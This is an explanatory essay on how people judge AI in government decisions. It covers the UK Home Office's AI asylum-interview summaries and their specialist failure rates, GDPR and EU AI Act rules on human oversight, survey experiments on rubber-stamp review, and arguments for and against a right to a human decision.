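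*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the UK digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office extended the policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Specialists no longer check every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first assessment. Specialists then reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the 203.

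Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of all summaries. This figure is rough because it assumes the tool summarised every case the Home Office handled, about 70,000 over the four months. Even if the tool summarised only half of those cases, more than 99% of summaries went to caseworkers without a specialist's check.

The failure rates of 15% and 22% aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists may have used different standards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the rule for the later checks, under which a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this can't by itself make a summary fail. The published failure rates may therefore miss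 some of the omissions that would matter most to an applicant.

Caseworkers would struggle to find those omissions quickly, because the summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left this out to keep the tool simple, but some caseworkers said that reduced the time they saved. After the rollout, the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. There may have been few serious mistakes, but the specialists' results make it more likely that caseworkers missed some or didn't report them.

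The government says caseworkers don't depend on the summary. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, questions whether this happens in full, arguing that the tool would hardly save any time if caseworkers checked each summary against the entire transcript.

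The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read the transcript faster. Users in the pilot said the summaries refreshed their memory of the case. A record of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the minister's assurance or the barristers' inference.

Past experience suggests that caseworkers may read less thoroughly when they are short of time. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* found that the Home Office had sacrificed routine quality checks for productivity before it had these tools. Electronic Immigration Network reports that a later inspection found decision quality fell to an "unacceptable level" while the department was clearing its backlog. If caseworkers have strict targets, they may use the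 23 minutes they save to decide more cases instead of looking more closely at difficult ones.

So far, the tools haven't visibly made the asylum system faster. Electronic Immigration Network cites an Open Rights Group analysis which found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing, policy or the kinds of claims could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tools caused the slowdown.

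The applicant is best placed to spot a missing fact, but the Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it has used AI or show them the summary. Applicants can correct the interview record and can usually appeal against a refusal. An appeal might reveal that the caseworker overlooked something, but the applicant would have no way of knowing that the summary caused the mistake.

The barristers concluded that keeping applicants uninformed is likely to be unlawful. They gave that opinion for a campaigning client, and no court appears to have ruled on the tools. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend them, and the borders inspectorate has asked the group for information while it chooses its inspection topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny.

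No published poll appears to have asked the wider public about the asylum tools. In the surveys described earlier, people generally preferred AI that assists an official to AI that decides, so they might well approve of the tools as the Home Office describes them. They could change their minds if they knew that specialists had failed at least 15% of sampled summaries, or that applicants never see the summaries.

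### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

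Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise an agency could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan, so having a person sign off at the end doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22.

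The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with rules that allow solely automated decisions in more circumstances, provided that people can learn about the decision, challenge it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as political opinions and ethnic origin, which are often central to an asylum claim. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so the rules would apply to an asylum refusal only if the caseworker's part in it was nominal.

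Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires that reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which is much easier than showing that they resist it. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

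These duties cover many systems for hiring, welfare, asylum and the courts, but they don't generally require a human to approve each decision. Even in countries where the Act applies, they may not cover tools like the Home Office's, because a system that only performs a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people. An agency could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory.

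The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include these four. Public authorities already using such systems by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless they change the design significantly. For now, European claimants and defendants must rely mostly on data-protection law and their own country's rules.

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement in post removals only when someone complains. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must give users at least six months to challenge a removal. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. In the UK experiment on benefit claims, this kind of appeal hardly changed people's preferences.

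### What people make of nominal review

*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, tested whether descriptions of AI in public services made people feel that they were losing control. Some of the descriptions included officials who merely rubber-stamp decisions. Each of 1,198 people in the UK read three descriptions, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. They then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" from 1 to 7, and also rated their trust in government.

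The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. The table gives averages across tax, welfare and bail, with trust calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| What the description said | Loss of control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or judges do the work, often slowly or inconsistently | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI does much of the work, with benefits such as speed and consistency | 4.50 | 3.71 |
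| The same benefits, but the government has become dependent on AI | 5.43 | 2.70 |
| The same benefits, but people struggle to challenge decisions | 5.36 | 2.76 |
| The same benefits, but nobody can tell how the AI reaches its results | 5.43 | 2.66 |

The 5.36 doesn't isolate the effect of nominal review, because it averages three versions of a description that combine several complaints. In the tax and welfare versions, a human must officially sign off each decision, but staff are so overwhelmed that they approve most without real examination. These versions also describe staff cuts, an AI that hears the first appeal, and long or expensive routes to a human. The bail version is about how hard it is to appeal and doesn't mention nominal review.

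The bail version of the description about dependence is a closer match, because in it judges increasingly defer to the AI's risk score without serious scrutiny. Loss of control averaged about 5.41, compared with 4.64 when the description gave only the benefits of AI in bail decisions and 4.21 when judges worked without it. The 0.77-point gap between the two AI versions is about half a standard deviation. But even this description also says that judges are losing their expertise and that experts are worried, so nominal review may account for only part of the gap.

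None of the descriptions in the experiment tests the effect of genuine review on its own. The descriptions that mention only benefits don't include an official who examines each case and can reject the AI's proposal. In the bail version, the AI makes an initial assessment, so readers may have assumed that a judge would decide, but the text doesn't say how carefully the judge would consider the case. People felt less in control when they read about weak oversight along with other problems, but the experiment can't show how much of that sense of control a careful reviewer would restore.

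The wording was also strong. In the tax description, the official was "a mere rubber stamp" and the whole system "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". People would probably react more mildly to a neutral account of the same office. The results are therefore a better guide to how people might react after a newspaper exposed nominal review than to what they think of it day to day.

Descriptions of AI's problems didn't seem to cause more alarm about bail, the most coercive of the three decisions, than about tax returns or welfare. Compared with the version without AI, the description of dependence on AI raised the loss-of-control rating by 1.50 points for tax returns and by 1.20 for both welfare and bail. The descriptions of the other two problems also had their smallest effect for bail. However, the texts differed between the three settings, and the bail version without AI described judges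 as tired, biased and inconsistent, which may have made AI look better.

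## Why acceptance stays low for coercive and foundational decisions

In the experiments on courts and refugee placement, adding a human raised fairness ratings by about as much as it did for milder decisions. But acceptance starts much lower for sentencing, asylum and law-making than for benefits, so a similar gain still leaves it low. It may start lower because people fear mistakes, want somebody to hold responsible, or doubt that software can feel, show mercy or understand an individual. They may also distrust the state, whatever tools it uses. The evidence best supports the explanation that the stakes are high and people believe these decisions call for human judgement. The use of state force may add to the objection, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the harm it can do.

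### Five qualities that predict acceptability

The survey by Eriksson and colleagues covers the widest range of decisions, with 100 uses and treatments of AI. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each one (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was. The shares who ticked each quality predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, even though the researchers predicted each item from the other 99. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. The 2026 journal version has the same sample size and the same 91.4%.

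The researchers fitted a separate equation to 40 uses of AI by organisations. The table shows how people saw five of these uses. The bottom row shows how much the predicted rating would change if everyone, rather than no one, ticked a quality.

| Use of AI | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% | 1.85 |
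| Asylum and immigration cases | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% | 2.42 |
| Drafting new policies | 69% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 65% | 2.62 |
| Hiring, without human review | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% | 2.73 |
| Eligibility for benefits | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% | 3.59 |
| Effect on predicted rating | −1.64 | +1.05 | −2.27 | −2.62 | −0.99 | |

The equation starts at 5.92, its prediction for a use that nobody associates with any of the five qualities. For sentencing, it gives:

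5.92 − (1.64 × 0.91) + (1.05 × 0.20) − (2.27 × 0.39) − (2.62 × 0.50) − (0.99 × 0.62) = 1.83

That prediction is very close to the actual 1.85, although sentencing was one of the 40 uses the researchers fitted the equation to. If nobody thought AI sentencing reduced accountability, the prediction would rise to 2.44. If half as many people also thought it risky, the prediction would rise to 3.19, still below the scale's midpoint of 4.

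This calculation only illustrates how several objections can add up. The equation describes how uses of AI differ, and may not predict what would happen if a government changed one of those uses. Adding a judge to AI sentencing, for example, would probably make it seem less risky, less unnatural and more accountable. Some people who rated it badly may have objected mainly to the lack of a judge.

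The five qualities may also matter less than the answers suggest, because people who dislike a use of AI may tick every criticism listed. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable and people who didn't, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, which is still a lot but about half the original figure.

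### Somebody to hold responsible

Worry about accountability is high for all five decisions and varies little between them. It was almost as common for benefits (60%) as for sentencing (62%), and that difference changes the predicted rating by only 0.02 points. Lost accountability may help explain why people are wary of AI in official decisions generally, but not why they object to it much more for sentencing than for benefits. Most of the predicted gap between the two comes from unnaturalness (0.79 points) and risk (0.69 points).

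People may also worry about accountability when a human makes the decision. 81% said that justifying a personal decision by citing AI advice, as in "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it", reduces accountability, the highest share for any of the 100 items. People may object to an official who uses a recommendation to avoid responsibility as much as to software that decides alone. If so, a reviewer restores accountability only by giving their own reasons, which a nominal reviewer can't do.

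### Fear of error

Fear of mistakes can't fully explain low acceptance, because most Global Dialogues participants rejected AI sentencing even when told to assume it was more accurate than humans. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested the same idea by telling people how a decision had turned out.

In one story, a car had hit a child, and surgery could prevent paralysis but carried a 5% risk of death. Either a doctor or a computer decided to operate, and the child recovered. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the decision-maker should be making such decisions or be forbidden to. The computer averaged 2.71 and the doctor 3.43. In a similar story about a military drone strike, a good result raised the ratings of both the computer and a human officer but didn't detectably narrow the gap between them.

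One success doesn't prove that a computer is reliable, so participants could still have feared its next decision. Bigman and Gray therefore ran another study in which 201 people chose who should decide about the surgery. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it.

When other participants rated the doctor or the computer separately, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no detectable difference, which weakens the apparent support for the view that better AI would win people over. People may give accuracy much more weight when they can see what they would lose by rejecting it. A government that simply announces an accurate sentencing system doesn't give them that comparison. Surgery also has an obvious measure of success, while it is much harder to say what a 95% success rate would mean for prison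 sentences.

### State force or high stakes

A prison sentence uses force and can ruin a life, so a low rating for AI sentencing could reflect either feature. The equation from Eriksson and colleagues offers a rough test of whether people object to force itself. If they object to force over and above the five qualities, coercive uses should score lower than the equation predicts.

| Use of AI | Predicted | Actual |
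|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| First police interrogation of a suspect | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.82 | 3.70 |

Only traffic tickets score lower than predicted, and the difference is small, so this comparison shows no extra penalty for coercion. It isn't conclusive, though, because people who dislike state force may have expressed that by ticking "risky" or "unnatural", and the equation would then already include their objection.

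Bigman and Gray's studies also suggest that people can object just as strongly when the state isn't involved. Participants considered it less permissible for a computer than for a human to make life-and-death decisions while driving, by 1.6 standard deviations, and the gap for parole decisions was almost exactly the same. The scenarios differed in many other ways, so the match may be partly luck, but the driving result shows that a very large gap can occur without coercion.

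The best evidence that coercion does matter comes from medicine. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences were identical. Yet they accepted both human and machine nurses who disobeyed an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. They seem to have objected to a machine overriding someone's will, rather than to any machine acting on its own in a hospital.

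But forcing medication on someone is also more drastic than disobeying an order, so the higher stakes could still explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the medicine, the risks and the result the same, and vary only whether the patient agreed to take it. Researchers could run a similar test for government by comparing a $2,000 fine with the refusal of a $2,000 grant. The amounts would be equal, but only the fine would take money from the person by force.

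### Judging people and applying rules

People sometimes find one use of AI much more acceptable than another even though they consider both equally risky. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 68% saw a risk in AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first, and 68% saw one in AI that judges small claims and civil disputes. But triage scored 3.75 for acceptability and judging disputes 2.64. Similarly, 55% saw a risk in automatic traffic tickets and 55% in university admissions, but tickets scored 3.70 and admissions 2.90.

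The distinction between applying a fairly clear standard and weighing someone's arguments or merits fits these pairs better than coercion does, since a traffic ticket is coercive and a university place is not. This reading is tentative because it rests on four uses out of 100, but an experiment on rule enforcement supports it.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) asked 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. One group read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them. The other read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to set them. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, with higher numbers favouring the AI.

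The average was 46.9 for enforcing the standards and 34.5 for deciding them. The first figure is close enough to 50 that people may have had no overall preference, while the second shows a clear preference for the human. In explaining their answers, 52% of those who read about deciding the standards said moral decisions need human emotion or judgement, compared with 33% of those who read about enforcing them. AI's lack of selfish motives was a more common reason in the enforcement group (35%) than in the other group (18%).

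In the researchers' four other experiments, people preferred companies that used AI to enforce ethical rules. For a bank, AI enforcement scored 5.24 out of 7 and a human enforcer 4.21. But participants had read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits, so a human enforcer had an obvious reason to cheat. Judges' pay doesn't depend on the sentences they give, so AI would probably have less of an advantage over them. The experiments also measured purchase intentions and beliefs about ethical results in private companies, not acceptance of state decisions.

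Even so, the distinction helps explain the low acceptance of AI in rule-making. Someone who writes a law has to decide what the standard should be, with no existing rule to settle it. The distinction would also fit the Global Dialogues finding that many more people welcomed AI that applied existing rules than AI that shaped new ones. Sentencing lies in between, because the law sets limits but the judge decides what a particular offender deserves within them. People might object less to AI that calculates a fixed penalty than to AI that chooses a sentence between two and ten years, but nobody appears to have tested this.

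Some people may also think software can't understand what makes them different from everyone else. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* describes research in which 446 people in the UK considered AI that scores traits such as loyalty, integrity and aggression. Forty percent found this unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable, and those who expected the AI to be less accurate were less willing to accept it. Fear of being misjudged is partly fear of error, but even an AI that is very accurate on average might not reassure someone who believes they are an exception.

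People may also give humans more freedom to make exceptions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a study in which a rescuer at sea could save either two drunk people who had caused an accident or one innocent victim. Participants condemned a robot that saved the two, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. If the same is true in court, people might forgive a judge for an unusually lenient sentence but treat the same sentence from an AI as a malfunction.

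### Feeling, thinking and having something to lose

Bigman and Gray suggest that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they think machines lack a full mind. Bigman and Gray distinguish agency, the ability to think and plan, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or compassion.

In a parole study, 240 people read about either a committee of experts and community representatives or a supercomputer called CompNet. Permissibility averaged 3.42 out of 5 for the committee and 1.80 for CompNet. The committee also scored higher on experience (3.70 against 1.20) and, by a smaller margin, on agency (3.88 against 2.73).

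Beliefs about thinking and planning seemed to matter more than beliefs about feeling, even though people saw a smaller difference there. Bigman and Gray's estimates imply that the former explained about half of the gap in permissibility and the latter about a ninth, leaving about two-fifths unexplained. But in their first study of a drone strike, beliefs about feeling explained about two-thirds of the gap. These estimates rest on correlations between people's answers, and they vary too much to show which mental ability people consider essential.

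The wording of the parole story probably favoured the committee. Participants read that parole depends on a prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony, and that CompNet was a machine for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". A story about predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend might have produced a smaller gap.

Still, 1.6 standard deviations is more than six times the fairness gap between humans and algorithms in the first experiment on John Smith's cases. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine *should* make the decision, which is closer to acceptance than a fairness rating is. The court experiments may therefore make human review look like a more complete remedy than it is. A judge's involvement can make a procedure seem as fair as an ordinary trial while some people still think AI has no place in it.

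Making a machine seem more emotional did not raise acceptance by a statistically significant amount. The computer in the surgery story received a permissibility rating of 2.43 when it spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions, compared with 2.29 when it spoke flatly and said it had none. This was a weak test, because even the expressive computer scored only 1.95 out of 5 for its ability to feel.

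People accepted the machine more when it only advised a human, who can supply the feeling and thought they find missing in the machine. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer and 4 chose the computer alone, but 32 still chose the doctor alone.

Many people in Global Dialogues gave a related reason for keeping humans in charge, which was that the AI isn't affected by the decision. That may well matter to them, but it can't by itself explain why they accept AI less in some decisions than in others, because an AI has no more to lose, and feels no more, when it rejects a job applicant than when it sends someone to prison. People would also have to believe that compassion, or having something at stake, matters more in some decisions. Many probably do, but the studies described here haven't tested this directly.

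### Distrust of the state

Support for AI in public administration rises with trust in government, and people who distrust the state may dislike AI as one more of its tools. But distrust doesn't explain the pattern of answers in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues very well. AI that watches public spaces for possible crimes scored 4.35, and AI that predicts and prevents crimes scored 4.00. Both should have scored badly if fear of state power were the main problem. AI that manages elections did score low, at 2.99, but people may have been worrying about hacking or mistakes.

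Participants in John Smith's cases rated a human judge's sentence as fairly imposed, so a low opinion of the courts doesn't explain the objection to AI sentencing either. People who distrust officials sometimes see AI as an improvement, as they did when an algorithm supplemented a police officer's analysis. Distrust of officials can therefore raise or lower acceptance of AI, depending on whether people expect it to restrain officials or serve them.

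Average acceptance levels may hide differences between people. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's trust in AI verdicts, and how fair they considered them, depended on their general attitudes towards AI, their political and moral beliefs, and whether those beliefs suited the setting where the AI was used. Two people could reject the same AI judge because one expects it to be too harsh and the other too lenient.

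### The case for a right to a human decision

Surveys can show that people want a human to decide, but they can't establish that people have a right to one. Many governments have endorsed such a right. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that support human review of important AI decisions by someone with the final say. But when Huq examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. The right could mean that a human must approve every refusal, or only that people can appeal afterwards.

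The most obvious justification for human involvement is that humans catch mistakes that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accept that this is plausible today but expect it to become less convincing as machines improve. They look for a justification that would hold even if AI made better decisions than humans.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant one day, and knowing this encourages the juror to see the accused as an equal. In their view, an AI's verdict wouldn't be an act of self-government, however accurate it was, because an AI can't stand trial. They say the legal system will be ready for AI judges when AIs can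 also be defendants.

Role-reversibility is a stronger version of the argument that many people endorsed in Global Dialogues, because a judge accused of a crime would face the same courts as everyone else. It also works well for legislation, since members of parliament have to obey the laws they pass. It works badly for asylum, because an official who decides claims in their own country will almost certainly never have to seek asylum there, so a human caseworker comes close to failing the test too. Role-reversibility is therefore a poor basis for a right to a human decision on asylum, one of the cases where a wrongful refusal does the most harm.

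Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. If, for example, its purpose is to stop judges from being cruel to people they look down on, an AI that had no contempt for anyone and that the public could correct might not need the same restraint.

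Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, also connect their argument to mercy. They think that imagining oneself in the defendant's place makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A programmer could tell software to reduce sentences for young offenders, but that would be another rule, and mercy often means setting a rule aside. However, judges may show mercy to some defendants more readily than others. How much mercy matters to the public is also unclear. In the larger bail experiment, doubts about whether the algorithm understood John's perspective explained only a little of the gap in fairness.

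The philosopher David Estlund argued that even if experts know best, that alone doesn't give them the right to rule people who could reasonably reject their authority. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts this argument to algocracy, or rule by algorithm, which raises a similar problem when people can't follow the algorithms' reasoning. Publishing the code wouldn't help if nobody could understand why it produced a particular result. People would be living under coercive decisions that they could neither assess nor take a meaningful part in making.

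Danaher considers two responses, resisting the use of such systems and finding ways for people to keep up with them, and doubts that either would succeed without endangering other things we value. The argument also raises a problem for human review, because a judge who can't follow an AI's reasoning can accept or reject its proposal but can't explain to a defendant why it was right.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes human government illegitimate only because it leads officials to violate the public's rights and their own obligations, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. The paper concludes that standards designed for human rulers may not apply to algorithms. But a court or ministry still has a duty to give reasons when it hands the work to an algorithm. Danaher's objection therefore seems sound when applied to the institution, though it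 would be much weaker if people could follow the AI's reasoning.

It probably isn't the public's main objection, however, since making the bail procedure easy to follow didn't narrow the algorithm's gap with the judge.

According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq considered the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. Huq would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. The Dutch childcare benefits affair supports this view. Officials were already examining the claims, so a right to a human decision would have done little to help the families.

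Public opinion could also change. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may in time call for AI to make government decisions. Re and Solow-Niederman, two legal scholars, describe how this might happen. They say courts currently value "equitable justice", in which judges use moral discretion, especially in criminal cases. AI judges would be efficient and would at least appear impartial, which could lead lawyers and the public to value "codified justice" more. People might then accept AI sentencing because their idea of justice had changed to suit it. If a government introduced AI first and measured acceptance ten years later, a favourable result wouldn't prove that it had been right to do so.

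### Whether accuracy should outweigh discomfort

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 genuine refugees, and an AI would wrongly refuse 5. If a government keeps the officials because voters dislike AI, 5 more of every 100 refugees could face deportation to a dangerous place. It is hard to see why the voters' discomfort should outweigh that harm.

Langford (2020) argues that critics of automation should rely on evidence and weigh human failure against machine failure. Showing that an AI makes mistakes isn't enough if the officials it would replace make more. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that arguments based on human failings often overlook how complex both human and machine decision-making are. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

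That reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. A court can check whether a defendant came back for trial, so it can compare an AI's predictions with a judge's. Asylum claims also have a correct answer, but officials rarely learn what it was. For sentencing, no later event shows whether four years was the correct sentence for a robbery. Data can help a ministry estimate how many crashes a nine-hour limit for lorry drivers would prevent, but it can't settle how much income drivers should give up to prevent them. Even if an AI is more accurate than humans at the factual part of these decisions, the government still has to choose what to do with the answer.

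Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance doesn't guarantee perceived legitimacy, which is another reason not to dismiss public discomfort. Social media companies let people reach enormous audiences cheaply, but the public still questioned the companies' right to set the rules for speech, and governments moved to regulate them. An accurate AI that lacked public support could face similar resistance. This should matter even to someone who cares only about results, because a system does less good if people refuse to cooperate with it.

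Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises set the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms, and offer a credible way to challenge decisions. None of this requires a human to approve every case, so it might cost much less. Whether it would raise acceptance is uncertain. Offering an appeal did little to raise acceptance in the UK welfare experiment, but that experiment didn't test Abiri's other proposals.

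In some cases, a government may be able to have both accuracy and public support. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once they could see that it saved more patients. In the experiment on refugee placement, people rated a full human analysis plus an algorithm's assessment as the fairest procedure, and they also expected it to be the most accurate. However, this procedure saves no labour.
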